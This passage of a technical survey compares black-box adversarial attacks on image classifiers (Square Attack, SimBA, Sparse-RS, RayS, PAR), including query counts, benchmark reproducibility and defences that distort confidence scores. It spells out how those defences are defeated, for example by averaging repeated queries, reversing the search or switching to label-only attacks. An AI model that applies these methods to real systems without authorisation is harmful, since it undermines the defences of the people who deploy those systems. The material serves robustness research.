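The squares of the perturbation's sizes in A and B must add up to at most ε². Once the limit is used up, the attack can strengthen the perturbation in A only by weakening it in B.

An attack that spreads its changes evenly can fail badly under an L2 limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. With an L2 limit of 2.5, SignHunter left robust accuracy at 94.9% because it changes all 784 pixels equally, by only 0.09 each. Square Attack, which can concentrate its changes, reduced robust accuracy to 2.4%.

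### Square Attack under an L2 limit

The L2 version of Square Attack moves part of the perturbation from one place to another at each step:

1. Choose two square windows of the same size at random.
2. Set the perturbation in one window to zero.
3. In the other window, add a new pattern to the existing one, with a random sign for each colour channel.
4. Scale the result so that it uses everything the two windows held before, plus any part of the limit that earlier clipping left unused.
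5. Query the model and keep the change if the loss rose.

The squares of the sizes add here too. If the emptied window held 0.8 and the other held 0.6, the strengthened window ends up with √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. With these sizes, if both windows already followed the gradient perfectly, the move would raise the loss only if the gradient in the strengthened window was more than twice as long as in the emptied one. In practice, a move can also help by removing a harmful pattern or adding a useful one.

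The new pattern has two centres with opposite signs. For a window 8 pixels wide, it looks like this before scaling, with all values multiplied by 100:

```
  4    4    4    4   −4   −4   −4   −4
 10   10   10   10  −10  −10  −10  −10
 21   21   21   21  −21  −21  −21  −21
 21   46   46   46  −21  −46  −46  −46
 21   46  146   46  −21  −46 −146  −46
 21   46   46   46  −21  −46  −46  −46
 21   21   21   21  −21  −21  −21  −21
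 10   10   10   10  −10  −10  −10  −10
```

The attack may also rotate the pattern by 90 degrees. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful L2 perturbations tend to change a few pixels a lot and the rest very little. They also found that the contrast between the two halves reduced the number of queries needed.

This contrast is surprising given the earlier argument for shared signs. If all the gradients in a window are equal, the pattern's two halves cancel, so the pattern can help only where the gradient varies.

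The evidence that a second centre helps is weak. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged 616 queries with two centres and 650 with one, and failed on 0.7% of images either way. But ten two-centre runs with different random seeds averaged 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12, so the 616 was unusually low. Giving every value its own random sign had a much clearer effect, raising the mean to 1,050 queries and the failure rate to 3.3%.

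### SimBA: single pixels or waves across the image

A useful direction can change pixels across the whole image, not just in one area. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, which changes the image along one direction at a time from a fixed set. The directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The attack picks one at random, adds it with a step size of 0.2 and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the direction, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it leaves the image unchanged. It never uses the same direction twice.

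Guo and colleagues tested two sets of directions. In the first, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In the second, called SimBA-DCT, each direction is a cosine wave that covers the whole image, and the attack begins with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies.

The two kinds of step have the same L2 size, but a pixel step changes one value by 0.2, while a wave step that covers one colour channel of an image 224 pixels wide typically changes each value by about 0.2/224, or 0.0009. That is less than a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

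If the loss is linear, a step along direction q changes it by 0.2 × |Σ g_i q_i|. The squares of these sums add up to |g|² over any complete set of directions, so a full set of waves has no advantage over pixels. Low-frequency waves can do better only if they contain more than their share of the gradient. They probably do if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which is also why squares work.

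On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave lowered the probability of the true class for 98% of the waves that Guo and colleagues sampled. For single pixels, the figure was 73%. In attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, waves needed fewer queries but failed slightly more often:

| Directions | Untargeted: median queries, success | Targeted: median queries, success |
|---|---|---|
| single pixels | 944, 98.6% | 7,038, 100% |
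| low-frequency waves | 582, 97.8% | 4,854, 96.5% |

Some images seem to need finer detail than the waves provide, just as coarse blocks can miss fine patterns. On CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide, waves took more queries on average than single pixels (353 versus 322).

Learned directions haven't improved much on waves. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) computed a set of directions from gradients. They easily beat single pixels but were no better overall than waves with a well-chosen number of frequencies. SimBA remains in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline.

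Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the L2 Square Attack with SimBA-DCT and Bandits, using an L2 limit of 5 and up to 10,000 queries. The query counts below cover only images on which all three attacks succeeded.

| Model | Failures: Bandits, SimBA, Square | SimBA: mean, median queries | Square: mean, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.8%, 35.5%, 7.1% | 647, 552 | 352, 181 |
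| ResNet-50 | 6.8%, 12.7%, 0.7% | 563, 446 | 287, 116 |
| VGG-16-BN | 10.2%, 7.9%, 0.8% | 421, 332 | 217, 80 |

Bandits needed at least 1.5 times as many queries as Square Attack on average, and its median was at least twice as high.

SimBA is at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed to keep the perturbation small, while Square Attack uses almost the whole limit from the start. SimBA also can't undo a step, since no later direction can cancel an earlier one. After T kept steps of 0.2, the perturbation has a length of 0.2√T, so it reaches the limit of 5 after 625 steps. At about 1.5 queries per step, this takes fewer than 1,000 queries, and any remaining queries are useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the perturbation reached the limit.

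Square Attack did worse in targeted attacks on Inception v3. With up to 60,000 queries on 200 images, it failed on 33.5% of them, compared with 25.5% for SimBA and 24.5% for Bandits.

### Sparse-RS: a limited number of pixels

An L0 limit restricts how many pixels the attack may change, but not by how much, so the attack must also choose which pixels to change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapts random search to this limit. The attack starts by giving k random pixels extreme colours, with each channel at 0 or 1. At each step, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours and gives the same number of new pixels random extreme colours. It keeps the swap if the loss improves.

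The attack moves and recolours pixels in the same trial. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it swaps about 15% of the changed pixels at first and 1.5% at the end. With k = 50 changed pixels, that is seven or eight pixels at first and one at the end.

Finding the best 50 pixels this way would take far too long, but the attack can succeed with pixels that are merely good. Croce and colleagues calculate the expected number of queries for a linear model in which each of d features can only be switched on or off. If the attack swaps one feature at a time, finding k of the best m features takes

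(d − k) k Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)) queries, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

For a 224 × 224 image, which has d = 50,176 pixels, finding exactly the best 50 pixels takes about 4 million queries, while finding any 50 of the best 5,000 pixels takes fewer than 3,000 queries.

Sparse-RS beat white-box attacks under this limit. On ResNet-50 with 50 changed pixels, the error rate was 95.8% after Sparse-RS and 81.2% after a version of PGD that had access to the gradients. Croce and colleagues say PGD did worse because it makes gradual changes, which don't suit the discrete choice of which pixels to change.

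### Patches and frames

A patch attack may replace everything inside one small square of the image. This square, the patch, is the limit, and the update regions are smaller squares inside it. Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, alternates between four trials that repaint part of the patch and one that moves the whole patch to a random position nearby. Both the repainted squares and the moves get smaller as the attack goes on.

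Testing moves and repaints of the patch in separate queries makes sense because each can hide the benefit of the other. If the attack did both at once, a harmful repaint could cause it to reject a good position. For targeted attacks, which use larger patches and have more queries, Patch-RS tries a move only once every ten steps.

Croce and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries. The query counts include failed attacks.

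| What the attack may change | VGG-16-BN: success, mean, median queries | ResNet-50: success, mean, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels anywhere | 97.6%, 737, 88 | 94.6%, 1,176, 150 |
| 150 pixels anywhere | 100%, 171, 25 | 100%, 359, 49 |
| one patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 87.8%, 2,160, 429 | 79.5%, 2,808, 438 |

Changing 50 pixels in freely chosen places fooled the models more often than changing a patch of 400 pixels. Under an L∞ limit, however, grouping pixels into a square saved many queries. An L∞ attack can eventually change every pixel and groups them only to test them faster, whereas a patch attack can never change pixels outside the patch.

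Attacks from 2026 relax the limits on the patch's shape and size. *STROKE* uses thin bars, and another attack, against object detectors, uses a patch that grows.

A universal patch has to work on new images at positions the attacker can't choose, so Croce and colleagues judged each change by the loss on 30 images with the patch at random positions. They replaced the images and positions every 10,000 queries so that the patch wouldn't depend on them. After 100,000 queries, 50 × 50 pixel patches made VGG choose the intended class about 71% of the time with Patch-RS and 73% with Square Attack's updates.

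A frame attack may change only a border around the image, so Sparse-RS changes the border's colours but not its position. In an image 224 pixels wide, a frame two pixels wide contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. Croce and colleagues report very high success rates with frames of this width.

### RayS: use the label to compare distances

If a model returns only a label, changing a region usually leaves the output the same. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary, where the label changes. It represents the perturbation as a direction made of +1s and −1s, multiplied by a radius r. The attack looks for the direction that reaches the boundary at the smallest r, and it succeeds once r is no larger than ε.

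It flips one block of the direction at a time, in the same coarse-to-fine order as SignHunter. After each flip, it sends one query at the best radius so far:

- If the model gives the right label, the attack discards the flip.
- If the model gives a wrong label, the boundary in the new direction is at least as near, and the attack finds it by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and the old radius.

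Suppose the best radius is 0.08 and a flip passes the check. The next queries might return the right label at 0.04, a wrong one at 0.06 and the right one at 0.05, so the boundary lies between 0.05 and 0.06. Locating it to within 0.001 takes about seven queries, while a flip that fails the check takes only one.

In the linear approximation, RayS's check at the old radius gives the same answer as the score-based acceptance test. If the original image has loss L₀, the loss at radius r in direction d is L₀ + r Σ g_i d_i. At the old boundary radius, a flipped direction therefore gives a positive loss exactly when its Σ g_i d_i is larger than that of the old direction. The standard acceptance test also uses only this yes-or-no comparison, so RayS loses little information by using only labels. Its main disadvantage is the extra queries needed to locate the new boundary. On a real network, the check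 can also miss a nearer boundary if the label becomes wrong and then right again before the old radius.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images with a mean of 574 queries, and Inception v3 on 98.9% with a mean of 748. The best of the three other label-only attacks succeeded on 36.0% and 39.9%, respectively, although those attacks were originally designed for L2 limits. SignHunter, which uses scores and changes similar regions, averaged 129 and 471 queries on the same two types of network in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Using only labels therefore seems to have required about 1.6 to 4.4 times as many queries, though the two attacks were tested on different images.

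Chen and Gu also attacked five CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 0.031, with up to 40,000 queries. Robust accuracy was:

| Defence | RayS | Square Attack | White-box PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| sensible adversarial training | 42.5% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| feature scattering | 44.5% | 55.3% | 70.4% |
| adversarial interpolation | 46.9% | 69.0% | 75.3% |

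On the last three defences, RayS did much better than attacks that had more information. Chen and Gu suggest that the loss can be misleading before an attack succeeds, because a higher loss doesn't always mean the image is closer to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem by directly comparing distances to the boundary.

### Patch-wise removal: start with too much noise

Other label-only attacks start from an image with enough noise that the model misclassifies it, then try to reduce the noise. In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) do this one patch at a time. They designed the method for vision transformers, where they found that the noise on some patches matters much more than on others for keeping the model wrong. On many patches, the attack could remove all the noise and the model would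 still misclassify the image.

The attack, called PAR, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into large patches and measure how much noise each one contains.
2. Remove all the noise from the patch that contains the most, leaving out patches where removal has already failed.
3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. Otherwise, put the noise back and mark the patch as failed.
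4. When there are no patches left to try, halve the patch width and start again.

The attack accepts a removal if the model still gives a wrong label. Every removal makes the perturbation smaller, so the attack doesn't need a score to measure progress. It can calculate the reduction before each query, but it has to query the model to check whether the label stays wrong. For example, if the total noise has an L2 size of 10 and one patch contains noise of size 6, removing that patch's noise leaves √(100 − 36) = 8.

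PAR works best as the first stage of another attack. Shi and colleagues ran several label-only attacks with and without it, using the same total number of queries. The table shows the median L2 size of the remaining noise on two models, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k and the convolutional network Inception v3, with Tiny-ImageNet images.

| Attack | Vision transformer: alone, after PAR | Inception v3: alone, after PAR |
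|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 16.37, 3.64 | 3.48, 1.39 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.96, 3.54 | 1.55, 1.03 |
| SurFree | 3.05, 2.18 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| CAB | 2.36, 1.24 | 1.10, 0.80 |

PAR alone left median noise of 4.33 and 1.46, more than SurFree or CAB. It removes whole patches and stops at a minimum patch size, so it can't make the small adjustments that other attacks make later.

Starting with PAR reduced CAB's median noise by 38% to 53% on five transformers and hybrid models, and by 19% to 38% on four convolutional networks. This fits the idea that patch-wise removal suits transformers especially well, but Shi and colleagues used different datasets for the two groups, so the type of network may not explain the difference.

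## Do the rankings hold on other models, at equal budgets and against defences?

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who designed one of the attacks. They chose the models, the query budget and the settings of the competing attacks, and those choices may have favoured their own attack. Independent comparisons mostly confirm that Square Attack needs the fewest queries on undefended models. But the ranking changes when the attack works inside a diffusion model, or when a defence alters the scores.

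### Independent comparisons on convolutional networks

Wang reran Square Attack and Bandits on three ImageNet models and also tested NES and ZO-signSGD, which estimates the gradient but uses only its signs. With ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on at most 0.5% of 1,000 images, while the other attacks failed on 2.2% to 13.2%.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) report in *Dashed Line Defense* that Square Attack is also by far the strongest score-based attack on BlackboxBench, a public benchmark of black-box attacks. In their own first trials, Bandits and SignHunter were too weak to give useful results.

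Dashtbani and colleagues used the benchmark's code to run five attacks on undefended models, again with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The mean number of queries was:

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 115 | 261 | 119 | 74 |
| SignHunter | 213 | 274 | 282 | 314 |
| Bandits | 213 | 338 | 210 | 428 |
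| NES | 347 | 548 | 395 | 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD | 371 | 497 | 396 | 1,615 |

The first four attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the images on every model, so these means leave out few hard images. ZO-signSGD succeeded on only 79% of the images on ResNet-50.

Square Attack came first on all four models, but only narrowly on VGG-16. Its settings may have weakened its results on CIFAR-10, where it started with squares 7 pixels wide instead of the original paper's usual 18.

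The lower ranks are less stable. Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter on WideResNet but more on ResNet-50. Results for the same attack also vary between papers. On a normally trained ResNet-50 with this limit and budget, three papers report means of 73, 78 and 74 queries for Square Attack, but 727, 854 and 428 for Bandits. If a new attack beats Bandits by a factor of 1.5, the settings used for Bandits could explain the whole difference.

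Wang also tried other schedules for shrinking the squares. Shrinking them sooner raised the mean on Inception v3 from 218 to 272 queries. Another schedule needed four fewer queries on ResNet-50 but 18 more on Inception v3. These differences are small compared with the lead over the other three attacks.

### Vision transformers

Square Attack also works well on ViT-B/16, even though this model lacks the overlapping filters that square updates suit. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

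Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allowed only 1,000 queries per image at ε = 0.05 in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images and ViT-B/16 on 97.9%, compared with 87.1% and 76.5% for Bandits. Both attacks did worse on the transformer, but Square Attack still outperformed Bandits.

Fu and colleagues found a larger drop on MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with attention. Square Attack fooled it on 84.9% of images within 2,500 queries, compared with 98.4% for WideResNet-50. The two models differ in more than their architecture, so the attention layers may not have caused the drop.

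Squares might work better on a transformer if they lined up with its patches. A 32 × 32 square covers four whole patches when aligned with the patch boundaries, but an average of 1.1 when placed at random. A 48 × 48 square covers nine when aligned and an average of 4.3 when placed at random. A square narrower than a patch can't cover a whole one, but aligning it would keep its change within a single patch.

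It isn't clear that covering whole patches helps, since the gradients may agree across patch boundaries. The attacks by Javeri and Fu and their colleagues don't vary how the update regions line up with the patches.

A grid attack could test this. On an image 224 pixels wide, blocks of 32 or 16 pixels already line up with the patches of ViT-B/16. Someone could run the attack with this grid and again with the grid shifted by 8 pixels, then do the same on ResNet-50. If the shift weakened the attack only on the transformer, alignment with the patches would probably be the reason.

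### A different order inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from it in steps, often working on a compressed version called a latent. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, adapted six attacks to change the latent instead of the pixels. They tested them on 1,000 images and eleven models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. This table shows the average accuracy that remained after up to 360 queries per image, for four of the attacks:

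| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | MLP-Mixers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.8% | 31.2% | 13.9% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 33.8% | 12.0% |
| Square | 38.7% | 44.7% | 21.5% |
| SimBA | 77.8% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Square Attack did worse than NES and Bandits on all eleven models. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing all the latent values at once works better than changing a few. Neighbouring latent values may also have less similar gradients than neighbouring pixels, because each latent value affects a whole area of the image.

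The attacks had the same limit in the latent space but changed the final images by different amounts. Square Attack's images stayed slightly closer to the reference set than those of NES or Bandits, as measured by FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images. Smaller changes may partly explain its lower success. The experiment shows that squares have no general advantage outside pixel space, though it doesn't overturn the results on pixels.

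### How query counts and budgets mislead

The mean number of queries over successful attacks is especially misleading when the model has a defence. In one test by Dashtbani and colleagues, a defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%. The mean fell from 74 queries to 14, because the attack succeeded mainly on images where it could fool the model almost immediately. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean instead rises from 74 to about 5,150.

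The ranking in the diffusion test also depends on the budget. After 360 queries, SignHunter had reduced accuracy to 22.5% and NES to 24.2%. After 720 queries, NES was ahead, at 12.6% compared with 14.3% for SignHunter. Neither gap is large, but a paper that reported only one budget would name a different winner depending on which it chose. A graph of success against queries avoids this problem.

Results from the same paper don't always agree either. Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded against one version of their defence on 59.9% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but on 69.3% of all 10,000 test images. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error for 1,000 images is only about 1.5 percentage points. Counting images that the model had already misclassified would add only about two points, so some other difference between the tests must matter.

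Suya and colleagues also note that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. When they gave one such older attack access to surrogate models, the new attack was no longer better. The same concern applies to any attack that uses a surrogate to choose its regions, so a fair comparison would let the other attacks use the surrogate too, for example to find a better starting pattern.

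They also recommend harder tests and, for attacks that run on surrogate models, comparisons at equal computing time. Easy tests can hide real differences between attacks. In Wang's tests on normally trained CIFAR-10 models, for example, all four attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

### What a fair test of regions would hold fixed

To find out whether one kind of region is better than another, a test should change only the regions. Everything else should stay the same:

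- the starting pattern
- the rule for setting or flipping signs
- the schedule of region sizes, measured by area
- the loss
- the images, the query budget and the random seeds

The Square Attack ablation showed that the starting pattern and the sign rule alone can change the number of queries considerably.

Using the same images also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two versions of an attack each succeed on about half of 1,000 images. Version A succeeds on 40 images where B fails, and B succeeds on 20 where A fails, so A leads by two percentage points. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of images gives the lead a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. Comparing the results image by image gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, which makes the lead much more convincing.

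Several seeds are still necessary, because the result for an image depends on which regions the attack happens to try first.

### Noise makes small regions hard to test

Some defences add noise to the scores. Suppose that the attack queries both the current image and the changed image, and that each answer has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between the answers then has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the change truly raises the loss by G, the acceptance test wrongly rejects it with probability

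Φ(−G / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

If all the gradients in a square agree, the gain is proportional to its area, so halving the side divides the gain by four. If a square 16 pixels wide gains σ, the error rates are:

| Side in pixels | True gain | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4σ | 0.2% |
| 16 | σ | 24% |
| 8 | σ/4 | 43% |
| 4 | σ/16 | 48% |

With the smallest squares, the test is little better than tossing a coin. It also accepts many changes that make the perturbation worse.

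Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise, but the number of repeats needed grows quickly as the squares shrink. To reduce the error rate to 24%, the attack needs 16 answers per image for a square 8 pixels wide and 256 for a square 4 pixels wide. When answers are noisy, the attack should therefore use larger regions for longer.

Another problem with the usual loop is that it stores the best score instead of querying the current image again. Suppose the stored score was 2σ too high by luck. A change with a true gain of σ then beats it only if the noise in the new score is above +σ, which happens 16% of the time. If the attack queried the current image again as well as the changed one, it would accept the same change 76% of the time.

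Lucky scores are also hard to avoid. The highest of 100 noisy answers for equally good images is, on average, about 2.5σ too high. Querying the current image again prevents this but doubles the queries per test.

### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling, a defence by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the model's raw outputs by a random factor. This disrupts attacks that compare each new score with a stored one. Suppose the factor is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10 and the true loss is −1. If the factor is 0.5, the attack stores a loss of −0.5. A later change that improves the true loss to −0.8 can beat this only if its factor is below 0.625, which has a 1.3% chance of happening.

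On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the attacks had these success rates against two versions of the defence:

| Attack | Factor from 0.5 to 10 | Factor from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Square | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| ZO-signSGD | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Bandits | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 24.5% | 21.4% |

NES needed 19 times as many queries as Square Attack without the defence, but it succeeded more often against the wider range of factors. In this test, NES combines 60 samples before each step, which probably evens out some of the randomness. SignHunter doesn't retry a section until it restarts, so one lucky score can make it reject many useful flips.

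The defence makes the confidence scores less reliable. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

An attacker can adapt by repeating each query and averaging the answers. In a test with 1,000 attack steps on ResNet-18, averaging ten answers per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against the narrower range and from 36.3% to 42.5% against the wider one, but took up to ten times as many queries.

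### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense uses a fixed rule instead of noise. It divides the possible values of the loss into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow bands. As the true loss rises, the reported loss rises in half of the bands and falls in the others. The attacker doesn't know which kind of band an image is in.

With the settings from their experiments, where τ = 6, an attack could see these values:

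| True loss | Reported loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| −5.1 | −5.37 | start |
| −4.0 | −0.60 | yes |
| −3.1 | −0.87 | no |
| −2.0 | −3.20 | no |
| −1.1 | −1.47 | no |

After the second query, the attack rejects every real improvement until a single change makes the model misclassify the image. Changes to large regions are more likely to do this because they can change the loss more at once.

The defence's theoretical guarantee also depends on the size of these steps. Fu and colleagues analyse a random version of the rule and assume a fixed limit on how much one step can change the loss. If the two kinds of band are equally likely and τ = 6, a standard attack succeeds with a probability of at most 3% when the limit is 1 and at most 50% when it is 3. The guarantee is therefore much weaker against large squares that can change the loss a lot.

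They tested Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also adapted the attack with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score but does so less often as the attack continues. Success rates were:

| Model | Standard attack: undefended, defended | Annealing: undefended, defended |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4%, 27.7% | 41.9%, 39.1% |
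| RegNet-Y | 96.9%, 23.6% | 38.5%, 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9%, 9.0% | 22.0%, 18.6% |

The version of the attack with annealing, which Fu and colleagues present as the worst case for their defence, does badly even without a defence, and the defence lowers its success rate by only three to five points. The low success rates therefore come mostly from the annealing itself, and a better adaptation might succeed on many more images.

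AAA, an earlier defence from 2022, also changes the reported loss with a fixed rule, but its main version follows a smooth wave. Both Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues got past it by reversing the direction of the search whenever progress stopped. In a CIFAR-10 test by Dashtbani and colleagues, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the mean number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946.

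Dashed Line Defense keeps the label but can change the confidence a lot. If the scores are raw outputs and only two classes matter, the change from −4.0 to −0.60 in the example lowers the reported confidence from 98% to 65%.

### Gradient Confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, uses the model's own gradients to choose which scores to return. It searches for scores close to the real ones that would lead an attacker to infer a gradient in a different direction, and it never changes the predicted label.

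With 1,000 queries and ε = 0.05, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on ViT-B/16. SignHunter again did worse, with success rates of 14.5% and 21.4%.

For very small random changes, the share of wrong decisions is roughly the angle between the true and inferred gradients, divided by 180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, so about 15% of decisions would be wrong. That seems too low to explain such a large drop in success. But the formula doesn't cover large squares, and the defence gives the same misleading answer every time, so repeating a test can't correct the error.

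Javeri and colleagues also tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers gave a success rate of 24.0%, and reversing direction when progress stopped gave 30.1%. Both did worse than the standard attack, so these results are little evidence of what an attack designed for this defence could achieve.

The returned probabilities differed from the real ones by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The defence also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

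### Label-only attacks avoid these defences

All three defences leave the predicted label unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. In 2020, RayS fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image with a few hundred queries on average. With the same limit and budget, Square Attack succeeded on at most 59.6% of images against Random Logit Scaling on ResNet-50. The two tests used different images and possibly different weights, but the gap is large. For an attacker who can make several hundred queries per image, a label-only attack is probably better than trying to correct the scores.
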